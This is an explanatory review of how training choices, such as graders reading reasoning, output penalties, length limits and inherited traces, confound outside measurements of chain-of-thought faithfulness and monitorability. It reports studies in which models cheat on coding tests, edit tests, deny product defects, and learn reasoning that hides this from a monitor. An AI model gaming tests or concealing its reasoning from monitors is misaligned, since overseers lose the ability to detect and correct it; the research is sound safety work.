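# How undisclosed training exposure of reasoning confounds outside studies of chain-of-thought faithfulness and monitorability

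## What do these studies measure, and what does it mean for reasoning to be exposed in training?

Reasoning models are AI language models that write out their working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. For safety researchers, the chain of thought is one of the few places where the reasons for a model's decision might appear in readable English. They study its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what determined the answer. They also study monitorability, which is how well a monitor, usually a second AI model, can predict a property of the model's behaviour from what the monitor is shown, here mainly the chain of thought. Researchers outside the AI companies now publish scores for both and use them to compare models.

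Suppose an outside laboratory runs the same faithfulness test on two models from different developers, and Model A scores 80% while Model B scores 50%. The gap could come from the models' different sizes and designs, but the developers also trained them differently. During training, an automated grader may have read one or both models' reasoning and given lower marks whenever it revealed something embarrassing. If the developers have not published whether this happened, nobody outside knows, and nobody can infer it from the two scores.

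Young (2026) found gaps that wide in *Lie to Me*, which tested twelve open-weight models (models whose developers have published the parameters) and got faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young's table of the models lists architecture, parameter count and a short label for the training method, but not what the graders could read during training. Two of the twelve, the OLMo models from the research institute AI2, are fully open, with public training data and code, so an outsider could in principle look this up for them.

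### How developers train a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word or word-fragment across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue any passage but doesn't consistently work through problems. Many developers then give it a warm start, which is supervised training on example reasoning traces, so that it learns the layout and tone of written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. "Grader" here means anything whose score feeds the reward, whether it is a reward model (a network trained to predict which responses a judge would prefer), a language model acting as judge, or a scoring program.

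*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model of that name, is unusually specific about all this. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. The algorithm compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group and computed an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. The adjustment applies to the entire attempt, reasoning included. So a grader that never receives the reasoning still affects it, because the reasoning came along with the answer that earned the reward. Spillover is the name for changes in the chain of thought that come from training on outputs alone.

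Some graders receive only the model's output (the final answer, the program, the summary for the user), while others receive the full transcript, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used both kinds. Its helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, which the company says was meant to minimise interference with the underlying reasoning. Its harmlessness grader scored the reasoning and the summary together, to catch harmful content in either. A third component of the reward, computed from the chain of thought alone, was the proportion of words in the target language. DeepSeek added it because earlier versions had mixed English and Chinese. Outsiders therefore know that graders had access to the reasoning of this model, which is one of Young's twelve.

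### Exposure and pressure

Exposure means a grader could read the model's chain of thought during training. Pressure on reasoning means the reward depended on the content of the chain of thought. Exposure makes pressure possible but does not guarantee it.

Suppose a model attempts a coding task with weak tests twice and submits the same program both times, one that stores the expected test results instead of computing them. In the first attempt, the model writes in its reasoning that the tests check only two inputs, so hard-coding those will pass. In the second, it writes about clean design and never mentions the hard-coding. The scores below show how three invented graders might rate the two attempts out of ten.

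| Grader | Admits the trick | Silent about it | Exposure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the program only | 10 | 10 | no | no |
| Receives everything, scores only whether the tests pass | 10 | 10 | yes | no |
| Receives everything, marks down any mention of cheating | 4 | 10 | yes | yes |

With the first two graders, both attempts score the group's mean, so training favors neither. With the third, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 3, so the candid attempt gets an advantage of −1 and the silent one gets +1, which makes silence more likely after training. The program was identical in both attempts, so nothing in this pair discourages the cheating itself. A real group of sixteen might also contain honest solutions, and the same grader would then make those somewhat more likely too. How the two effects balance depends on how often the model cheats without saying so.

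Pressure can be benign. DeepSeek's language reward is pressure by this definition, and it made the text easier to read. DeepSeek's reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags is a borderline case. A program checking for the tags has to read enough of the transcript to find them, but the text between them doesn't affect this reward.

The distinction matters because companies have exposed reasoning by accident. OpenAI found that graders had access to the chain of thought in part of the training of several models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's evidence that little harm followed. Redwood accepts that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. That rules out strong pressure, but a grader could still mostly ignore the reasoning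 and, one time in a hundred, shift its score by a point on a ten-point scale because of it.

Whether such a weak effect matters depends on the share of training episodes affected, the size of the effect on reward, and the amount of training. A review by Redwood Research roughly estimates that if the reasoning's effect on reward has a standard deviation one ten-thousandth that of the reward overall, a million episodes would change the reasoning about as much as a hundred episodes in which the reasoning accounted for all the variation in reward. The review says that no strong evidence contradicts this linear scaling, but that the big companies' training teams probably know much more. If the estimate is right, even a very small effect on reward could matter in an enormous training run.

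### The hint test

Nobody can read off directly what determined a model's answer, so most faithfulness studies plant a cause and look for it in the text. This is the hint test. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, records the answer, then asks again with a cue added that points to a different option. In Young's version the cue always points to a wrong answer. It might be a remark attributed to a Stanford professor, a stray line of metadata that seems to contain the answer key, or a claim that the model itself chose that option in an earlier conversation. If the answer moves to the hinted option, the researcher counts it as changed by the hint and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue. The score is

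$$\text{faithfulness score} = \frac{\text{answers changed by the hint whose reasoning acknowledges it}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 500 questions, and the hint changes 120 of its answers. The reasoning acknowledges the hint in 78 of those 120 cases, so the score is 78/120, or 65%. The score excludes the 380 questions on which the hint changed nothing. A second model that changed only 40 answers and acknowledged the hint in 26 of them would also score 65%, though it would have changed its answer without acknowledging the hint 14 times, compared with 42 for the first model.

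The numerator depends on who decides what counts as acknowledgment. A chain of thought can mention the professor in passing and reach its answer another way, so researchers usually ask a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. On the same 10,276 changed answers, one of Young's two classifiers found acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases and the other in 82.6%.

Researchers also disagree about what a missing acknowledgment means. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) take faithfulness to mean that an explanation matches the model's true reasoning process, and they argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network's computation is spread over a vast number of simultaneous operations, so any account of it in sentences must leave things out, and the hint may be one of them. They sampled many chains of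 thought per question instead of one and measured how often at least one acknowledged the hint. For the professor hint, one small model, Google's gemma-3-4b-it, got close to 90% within 16 samples, while the two other models stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual markers, extra samples made little difference.

So the test probably counts some chains of thought as unfaithful only because they happened to leave out certain details. This is a fair defence of the chain of thought as an explanation, but it is less reassuring for monitoring. A monitor ordinarily sees one chain of thought per answer, so it would miss a cause that would have appeared only in another sample.

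### Monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It stresses that this depends on both the monitor and the agent, so a more capable monitor raises the score, and so does an agent whose reasoning is easier to follow. Some definitions include more than the chain of thought. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute also counts actions, outputs and any other available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by the institute's researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, defines monitorability as how reliably somebody could catch the agent misbehaving. Two studies can therefore both report "monitorability" when one monitor read only the reasoning and the other read the actions as well.

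Faithfulness and monitorability often go together, but a chain of thought can have either one without the other. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways for monitoring to fail: the chain of thought omits the relevant information, it contains the information in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or it states the information clearly and the monitor still gets the prediction wrong. Only the first has to involve a gap in what the model reported. A chain of thought in private shorthand, for example, could be perfectly faithful but useless to a monitor. An unfaithful one can still be useful. Suppose a coding agent's reasoning says it will delete a failing test because the test is out of date, when the agent actually chose to delete it for the reward for a clean pass. The stated reason is false, but the reasoning still gives the monitor the information it needs, which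 is that the test will be deleted. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as a more concrete target than faithfulness for this kind of work, and measures two aspects of it, legibility and coverage.

OpenAI sorts monitorability tests into three kinds. In an intervention test, which developed from the hint test, researchers change something in the model's prompt or surroundings and check whether a monitor can find, in the reasoning, why the behaviour changed. In a process test, they use problems with only a few valid routes to a solution and check whether the monitor can identify which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, they choose something they can establish reliably from the output, such as whether a program cheated on its tests, and check whether the monitor can predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

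### Reasoning that a task requires, and reasoning by habit

Models write out their reasoning for two reasons, and training pressure may affect the two differently. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls them necessity and propensity. Necessity means that the model could not do the task without writing out its reasoning. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it out as text and reads it in again. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to be written out. Propensity means that the model writes out its reasoning from habit, on tasks it could have done without writing anything out.

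A model can use a hint that names the answer without any working, but it needs working to use a hint that encodes the answer in a calculation. The LessWrong post *Where does hint following and concealment arise? A case study* reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when a hint needed computation, the computation appeared in the chain of thought. Most hint tests use simple hints, so they largely measure whether a model habitually mentions things it doesn't need to mention. Korbak and colleagues note that existing faithfulness tests do not separate this habit from the need to reason in text. Training with a grader that penalised admissions of hint use would probably weaken the habit before it removed working that the model needs to get the answer. If so, a model could score poorly on hint tests and still produce quite informative reasoning on hard problems.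 Even when a model needs to reason in text, the text only has to contain the reasoning that the task depends on, which may not include the model's motive.

No-CoT capability is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. As it rises, fewer tasks make a chain of thought necessary. CoT controllability is how often a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought may contain. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) measured it with more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction, such as to write the reasoning only in lowercase or to avoid certain relevant words. The score is the fraction of reasoning traces that comply, and models of that time scored low. The concern is that a model that can change its reasoning on request could also change it to evade a monitor.

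An OpenAI team including Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, used both quantities as proxies for monitorability and called them imperfect. Controllability measures what a model can do to its reasoning when prompted to, so it can miss the effects of exposure in training. A grader that marked down admissions, for example, would have changed the reasoning during training, without any instruction in a prompt or deliberate control by the model. OpenAI likewise cautions that low controllability does not guarantee high monitorability, because direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought could still degrade monitorability.

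## By what routes can training change what a model writes in its reasoning?

Exposure can distort a comparison between two models only if it changes their scores. Researchers at OpenAI deliberately included a monitor's verdict on the reasoning in the reward and showed that this can change scores. But training also affects the chain of thought when no grader has access to it, through rewards for the output, limits on length, and the example traces a model learns from.

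### Grading the reasoning directly

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported two experiments on different models. The first used OpenAI's most advanced model of the time while it was training on coding tasks. The model had found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work, and both had spread to nearly all its training tasks. The researchers could find these instances afterwards with a simple text search, so they could measure how many a monitor caught. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, prompted to look for cheating. It caught 60% of the instances when given only the actions and final outputs, and 95% when also given the reasoning. Its precision was similar, at 81% without the reasoning and 77% with it.

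For the second experiment, they trained a less advanced model and made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. The model could edit the tests, though they had instructed it not to, and they counted an attempt as cheating if the tests passed only because of the edits. One copy was rewarded just for passing the tests. It described its cheating so openly in its reasoning that, by halfway through training, GPT-4o caught almost all of it from the reasoning alone. Another copy was rewarded only if it passed the tests without triggering this monitor. It cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, so a developer might be tempted to train this way. But it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor's recall (the share of cheating it caught) fell to nearly zero.

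An outsider testing the two finished models would have found one highly monitorable and the other barely so, with nothing in their size or design to explain the difference.

The effect depended on the amount of training. Early on, the copy under pressure solved more tasks than the other copy and cheated no more. About a quarter of the way through, cheating that got past the monitor began to rise quickly. The monitor's near-zero recall is also close to a worst case, because the cheating was simple enough to need little written reasoning and the monitor had no access to the model's actions. Baker and colleagues expect more complex cheating to be harder to carry out without reasoning about it openly.

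Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), tried something similar on models the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, with a broad mix of training tasks. They scored monitorability as

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

which is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.25. One model earned extra reward for reasoning from which its later actions were hard to predict. Its score fell sharply, mostly because it wrote much less, though the score kept falling after the length had levelled off. Another model lost reward for mentioning any of three topics, including cheating on its tasks. Its score fell noticeably on only one of 13 evaluations, the one made up of impossible coding tasks. The researchers suspect that the three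 topics seldom came up in training, and they ran too few variations to make strong claims.

Narrow pressure may therefore lower a model's score only on tests of the penalised topic and leave its average score unchanged. Two outside studies could disagree about the same model because only one included such a test. Any effects of the accidental grading that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported could have been just as uneven.

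A monitor can influence a model's reasoning without contributing to the reward. While training its advanced model, OpenAI patched the tasks in which the monitor had caught cheating. Cheating that the model didn't mention in its reasoning could still earn reward, so repeated patching might favour it. Korbak and colleagues describe this as evolutionary pressure across training runs. Baker and colleagues raised the same concern earlier but found no evidence of the effect.

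### Spillover from graders that see only the output

Many developers hide the reasoning from graders to avoid changing it, but this is probably not enough. In the 2025 research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a team in the MATS mentoring programme trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on puzzles and penalised it for using a particular word in its answers. In some runs the word also disappeared from the reasoning, even though no grader read it.

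The model might simply have become less likely to produce that word anywhere, so the team also tried a penalty that depended on meaning. They rigged a puzzle so that the model could succeed only by reading or altering the program that checked its answer. A judge that read the model's explanations, but not its reasoning, penalised the model for saying that it had read the program. The average score for such admissions in the reasoning was about 0.32 without the penalty and 0.13 with it. The penalty also lowered the model's success rate from 93.8% to 82.6%. In a single run four times as long, the admissions score fell to 0.05 and the success rate was 87%, so the effect on the reasoning may well grow with longer training.

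The team proposed two mechanisms. First, the same parameters produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking text everywhere, including in its reasoning. Second, the model conditions its output on the reasoning before it, so candid reasoning tends to lead to candid outputs, which lose reward.

An invented example shows how this second effect works. A model gets 10 points for a right answer and loses 5 if its output discloses that it used a forbidden shortcut. It always uses the shortcut and always gets the answer right. Its output discloses the shortcut 60% of the time when its reasoning mentions it, and 10% of the time when its reasoning doesn't. The model therefore averages 7 points when its reasoning mentions the shortcut and 9.5 when it doesn't. Training will favour reasoning that doesn't mention the shortcut,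 even though no grader reads the reasoning.

In the discussion below the note, one of its authors set this out for a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Write $g_{\text{CoT}}$ for the change in the parameters that would make this reasoning more likely, and $g_{\text{out}}$ for the change that would make this output more likely given the reasoning. If the reward is the sum of a task score and a penalty on the output, the update to the parameters is proportional to

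$$(r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{penalty}})(g_{\text{CoT}} + g_{\text{out}})$$

Multiplying this out gives a term $r_{\text{penalty}}\, g_{\text{CoT}}$, through which the penalty on the output acts on the reasoning. The proposed remedy is to delete that term:

$$r_{\text{task}}\, g_{\text{CoT}} + (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{penalty}})\, g_{\text{out}}$$

The team calls this reward targeting. It still lets the penalty change parameters that the reasoning shares with the output. The team therefore pairs it with "mind and face", an idea from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which one model writes the reasoning and another writes the output.

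In a follow-up paper of November 2025, the same team tested both remedies in three settings, averaging ten runs for each result. One setting was a terminal puzzle similar to the rigged one, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Penalizing the output for naming the checking program almost entirely stopped the reasoning from naming it, though the model still got its answer from that program. With both remedies in place, the reasoning named the program about 85% of the time and the model did just as well at the task. With a judge in place of the word match, the detection rate in the reasoning was 0.17 without a penalty, 0.06 with one, and 0.21 with the penalty and both remedies.

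Another setting involved no misbehaviour. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the team penalised it for writing the fully expanded derivative in its output. This step disappeared from the reasoning as well, and the two remedies together restored most of it without reducing reward.

The third setting resembled the hint test. The team randomised the right answers to a set of questions, put each one in a hint, and penalised outputs that mentioned the hint. The model kept using the hints but mentioned them much less often in its reasoning. Applying both remedies restored the mentions but reduced the training reward almost to zero. Either remedy alone restored fewer mentions and reduced the reward less. A developer could therefore lower its model's score on a hint test by penalising answers that refer to a hint, without showing the reasoning to a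 grader.

It is harder to judge how much of this happens in commercial training. One commenter on the research note suspected that such a small model hardly distinguishes its reasoning from its answer, and expected less spillover in models that do. Another pointed out that the task required cheating every time, that the cheating needed little reasoning, and that the team had designed the reward to cause concealment. The team replied that the word penalties were the first ones it tried, so it had not had to search for the effect. The models also left out things they did not need to write down, so the experiments are evidence about what models tend to write, but offer little evidence about what they have to write to complete a task.

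Training can still put pressure on the reasoning when no grader sees it. In the example with the forbidden shortcut, the reasoning affects the output, and through it the average reward. Companies also train their models' outputs to follow usage policies, and Baker and colleagues warned that this could change the reasoning too, because the two share parameters. To judge how large this effect is likely to be in a given model, an outsider would need to know which outputs the developer penalised, how heavily and for how long.

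### Rewards for length, language and readability

Long chains of thought are expensive, so developers often reward short ones. This can change what the model leaves out, even though the reward depends only on the amount of text and not on what it says. Because the reward ignores content, few people would call it grading the reasoning, and it doesn't count as pressure under the strict definition.

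Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three open models, of 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, with three kinds of length pressure. One method cut off any attempt that passed a fixed limit, one rewarded the model for meeting a target length stated in the prompt, and one rewarded attempts that were shorter than others at the same problem. Running some of the models at several target lengths gave 15 settings.

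They did not measure faithfulness with hints. They asked whether a model's reasoning on one case helps an observer predict its answer on a similar case. If the observer is right in a proportion $a_{\text{no}}$ of cases without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

An observer who goes from 70% to 79% gains 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%. Faithfulness by this measure fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3's score fell by about half, from 38.4% to around 21%, when a target length cut its reasoning by about 70%. But the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's score rose from 29.8% to 33.1% with reasoning 65% shorter.

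Most of the loss came from the answers, which had become less consistent, while the reasoning had not become noticeably less frank. On patient records, for instance, the original Olmo3 predicted diabetes almost entirely from glucose level and named glucose in its reasoning. After length training it still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Its reasoning was therefore a worse guide to its answers, and its score on those records fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

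Monitorability, measured by planting an influence in the prompt, was less affected. When the influence was the user's opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original on g-mean². When it was a misleading remark in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favour one diagnosis, most models lost 0.1 or less. But the three models trained to the shortest target length each lost more than 0.2, and the smallest fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some chains of thought stopped mentioning the remark, and others mentioned it only as agreeing with a conclusion the model presented as its own.

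An outsider could not have spotted this from the length of the reasoning. The Olmo3 version with the shortest length target wrote more than one of the Qwen3 versions, yet it scored 0.49 and the Qwen3 version scored 0.83. How much training had shortened a model's reasoning was a better predictor, but for a commercial model, usually only the developer knows the original length.

Studies using other measures found different results. *Monitorability Is Trainable* applied a length penalty to GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, and used a language model to rate the completeness and readability of its reasoning from 0 to 4. Over 200 training steps, the combined rating fell from 3.794 to 3.480 on hard science questions and fell less on two other sets of questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also report that, in earlier work, MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect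 of a word-count penalty on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues found a reduction in toy tasks.

Rewards for language and readability, such as DeepSeek's language reward, act directly on the wording. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a November 2025 review of what open-weight developers have published, describes a stronger case. The Chinese company MiniMax trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a reward model biased toward long answers. M1 learned to exploit the bias by writing more, and MiniMax had to keep recalibrating the reward model.

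Such rewards could make a model's reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Keeping to one language makes reasoning easier for a monitor to follow, but a preference for tidy, confident prose could teach a model to leave out its doubts. The review lists the overall effect on monitorability as an open question. Human preferences can influence reasoning in the same way when a company shows users a summary of the reasoning and asks which response they prefer, because the summary may affect their choice.

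### Inheritance through training data

Developers also shape the reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, by choosing the traces for the warm start. According to *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, DeepSeek filtered an earlier model's output to get reader-friendly reasoning. The developers of Qwen3 removed traces that showed guesswork, were incomprehensible, or contradicted the final answer. Removing contradictions might make a model's reasoning a better guide to its answers, but a model that never sees admitted guesses may learn to guess without admitting it. The review raises a similar concern about filters that use a language model as judge. If the judge tends to reject traces that openly discuss misbehaviour, traces in which a model misbehaves without mentioning it are more likely to get through.

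A filter like this works much like a grader but doesn't contribute to a reward. A developer that selected the examples for their content could therefore still report truthfully that no grader had read the new model's reasoning.

The traces may also pass on effects of an older model's training. Suppose a grader penalised Model A for mentioning its doubts, and the developer then uses Model A's traces to warm-start Model B. Model B might also learn to leave out doubts, even if its own reasoning was never graded. Redwood Research says that OpenAI is known to train some models on the outputs of earlier ones, and that later models may inherit unmonitorable reasoning as a result. Redwood thinks it very plausible that inheritance and spillover both matter more than the small amount of accidental grading that OpenAI reported, but cites no experiment that tests this.

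There is evidence for part of the chain. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on reasoning traces from another model and compared which sentences of a trace each model attended to most. The two agreed more after the fine-tuning than before. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) gives a method for tracing steps in a fine-tuned student model's reasoning to the teacher model that supplied the traces, by checking which steps the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the student did before training. Habits of reasoning therefore seem to pass from one model to another. Neither study started with a model that had learned to withhold something under a grader, as a test of inherited exposure would need to.

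A different experiment shows that training data can change the reasoning without any example of the changed behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents, following a recipe by Haskins and colleagues. Some documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers. Others taught it that a monitor read its reasoning and that it risked shutdown if caught planning to conceal something. No document contained an example of disguised reasoning, and no reward acted on the chain of thought. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of the conversations where there was one, up from 0.7%, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 39.5% of the denials. A company is unlikely to choose such documents on purpose, but the result makes inheritance more plausible because it shows that supervised training alone can produce reasoning that is hard to monitor.

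A commenter on Redwood's review suggested that training a new model on traces from even a perfectly candid model could do some harm, by giving the new model the impression that its reasoning should look presentable. They guessed that the effect would be small if this training came before reinforcement learning.

### Training that raises monitorability

Some training raises monitorability, which makes exposure harder to detect. Guan and colleagues tracked two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose considerably at the start of both and then stayed roughly level, apart from a clear dip midway through the Codex run. The changes largely followed the length of the reasoning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested several families of open models in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* and found that this early gain depends strongly on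 the training data, particularly its variety. Two models could therefore score differently because one trained on a wider range of problems, even if no grader ever penalised either model's reasoning. A badly specified reward can lower monitorability, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

Direct pressure can also improve monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* introduces a reward for reasoning that makes the model's output more predictable than other reasoning sampled for the same question does. This counts as direct pressure because the reward is computed from the chain of thought. When the researchers applied it to the model that denied product defects, denials fell to 24.5% and the monitor's recall on the remaining denials rose to 93.1%. When they applied it to a small coding model that had learned to cheat while evading a monitor,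 recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. A later stage of training can evidently undo part of what an earlier grader did, so a good monitorability score is weak evidence that graders never penalised candid reasoning.

The direction of an effect therefore depends on both what the reward targets and which measure is used. A length penalty can lower faithfulness while barely reducing a monitor's ability to detect a user's influence. A penalty on one topic can lower the score on one of thirteen evaluations. The table lists each route and the direction of effect that the evidence or the mechanism suggests.

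| Route | What the grader sees | What changes | Expected direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty on admissions in the reasoning | Reasoning | The model stops discussing the penalised behaviour, some of which continues | Monitorability falls | Strong for simple cheating (Baker and colleagues) |
| Narrow penalty on a few topics | Reasoning | Mentions of those topics | Falls on related tests, with little change elsewhere | One training run (Guan and colleagues) |
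| Spillover | Output only | The reasoning grows to resemble approved outputs | Falls for things the task does not require the model to write | Repeated across several tasks, on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters |
| Length penalty or limit | Length only | Shorter reasoning and often less consistent answers | Faithfulness usually falls; monitorability mostly holds until compression is heavy | Moderate, with results that vary by model and measure |
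| Language or readability reward | Reasoning | Wording and layout | Unclear: easier to read, perhaps less candid | Developers report using it; effect on monitorability unknown |
| Inheritance | Nothing of the new model's; perhaps the older model's reasoning | Habits taken over from the older model's traces | Follows the older model | Reasoning patterns transfer; transfer of exposure effects is conjecture |
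| Patching tasks that a monitor flags | No reasoning; developers act on the monitor's reports | Which kinds of cheating still earn reward | Slight fall | Conjecture |
| Ordinary reward for correct answers | Output only | Often longer reasoning | Rises early, then levels off | Two large runs at OpenAI, plus tests on open models showing that it depends on the data |
| Reward for informative reasoning | Reasoning | The reasoning predicts the output better | Monitorability rises | One paper, on several models |

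## Why can a comparison across models not separate exposure from architecture or scale?

Outside researchers test a model after its developer has chosen the architecture, size, training data, graders and length of training, often together. The test gives one score that reflects all these choices. To attribute part of that score to scale or architecture, a researcher has to estimate what the model would have scored if only its scale or architecture had been different. This is usually impossible when outsiders don't know which models' reasoning was exposed during training.

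### The causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. The graph for these studies starts with the developer, meaning its budget, staff, products and attitude to safety. Arrows run from the developer to architecture, scale, the training recipe and exposure, and from each of those four to the score. For an open-weight model, an outsider can usually look up the architecture and scale and read something about the recipe, but exposure is usually undisclosed.

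Scale and score are connected in two ways. Scale can affect the score directly, which is what the researcher wants to measure. But the developer who chooses the scale also determines the exposure, which can affect the score too. For example, a rich company might train large models and pay people to build elaborate reward models for them, some of which read the reasoning, while a small laboratory trains small models and rewards them only for correct maths answers and passing tests. The large models would then be the exposed ones because of who trained them, not because of their size. A plain comparison of large with small models mixes the effect of scale with the effect of exposure, which makes exposure a confounder.

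### What a regression does when exposure is missing

Suppose a researcher has scores for many models and fits a straight line of score against scale, as Young did with the logarithm of the parameter count. Call the slope of that line $\tilde\beta$. If the researcher also knew each model's exposure $E$ (1 for exposed, 0 for unexposed), a fuller regression of the score $Y$ on scale $S$ would be possible:

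$$Y = a + \beta S + \gamma E + e$$

Here $\beta$ is the change in score per unit of scale among models with the same exposure, and $\gamma$ is the change that goes with exposure among models of the same scale. A third line describes how exposure varies with scale:

$$E = c + \delta S + u$$

Putting the third line into the second gives

$$Y = (a + \gamma c) + (\beta + \gamma\delta) S + (\gamma u + e)$$

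so the slope the researcher gets without knowing $E$ is

$$\tilde\beta = \beta + \gamma\delta$$

The estimated effect of scale is the true effect plus the product of the effect of exposure and the slope of exposure on scale. Statisticians call this Cochran's formula, and econometricians call it the omitted-variable bias formula. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves it by algebra alone, so it holds exactly in any dataset if the researcher fits all three regressions by least squares. Reading $\beta$ as the true effect of scale requires the further assumption that no other important variable is missing. With language models, most of the training recipe is missing too, so exposure is probably one of several sources of bias.

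For example, suppose scale has no effect on faithfulness scores, exposure lowers them by 30 points, and the share of exposed models rises by 40 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The researcher will find that scores fall by 12 points per tenfold increase ($0 + (-30) \times 0.4$) and may well report that larger models are less faithful.

The bias disappears only if exposure has no effect on scores or is unrelated to scale. When researchers can't measure a confounder, they often try to "sign the bias", as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes, by reasoning about the direction of each relationship. Here, it is uncertain both whether exposure raises or lowers scores and whether larger models have had more or less of it.

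Exposure can raise or lower monitorability, depending on what the grader rewarded. Baker and colleagues lowered it by penalising detected cheating, while *Monitorability Is Trainable* raised it by rewarding informative reasoning. That reward repaired damaged models, and when the researchers applied it to undamaged ones, monitors also became better at predicting safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) likewise disputes that training pressure on reasoning must lead to obfuscation. It proposes rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the output beyond what the prompt does, though it concedes that this doesn't guarantee better monitoring of any particular behaviour.

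How exposure changes with scale is no easier to guess. Companies offer their largest models to the public, so they might be more inclined to have a grader check those models' reasoning for harmful or unreadable text. But the companies that can afford the largest models also employ some of the researchers who have warned against grading the reasoning, and may have followed their advice.

| | Larger models exposed more often | Larger models exposed less often |
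|---|---|---|
| Exposure lowers scores | Scale looks worse than it is | Scale looks better than it is |
| Exposure raises scores | Scale looks better than it is | Scale looks worse than it is |

Treating exposure as a yes-or-no variable also makes the researcher's problem look easier than it is. In practice, $\gamma$ would average over the effects of graders that ignored the reasoning, graders that penalised candour and graders that rewarded it, and nobody has published how much training used each kind.

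### Four models and two explanations

In a hypothetical study, a researcher finds that two small models both score 80 and two large ones both score 50. The small models are unexposed and the large ones are exposed, but the researcher doesn't know this. The researcher can't tell from the scores alone whether size, exposure or both caused the gap.

| | Unexposed | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 80, 80 | no model |
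| Large | no model | 50, 50 |

Write $b$ for the effect of being large and $g$ for the effect of exposure, both in points, and assume for now that the two simply add. The scores then give one equation for two unknowns:

$$b + g = -30$$

The scores fit perfectly if scale alone lowers them by 30 points ($b = -30$, $g = 0$), and equally well if exposure alone does ($b = 0$, $g = -30$). Large models may even reason more openly than small ones, with grading hiding the difference ($b = +10$, $g = -40$). No calculation on these four scores can support one of these explanations over another.

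Even if both developers disclosed their exposure, this comparison could not separate exposure from scale, because every large model would still be exposed and every small one unexposed. Disclosure would show the researcher this problem and which model to look for next, namely a large unexposed one. If that model scored 80, like the small unexposed models, exposure would account for the whole gap. If it scored 50, like the large exposed models, scale would account for the whole gap, and if it scored 65, each would account for half. A small exposed model would work equally well if the effects of exposure and scale add. But if exposure lowers scores more in large models than in small ones, a small exposed model would show only the effect on small ones.

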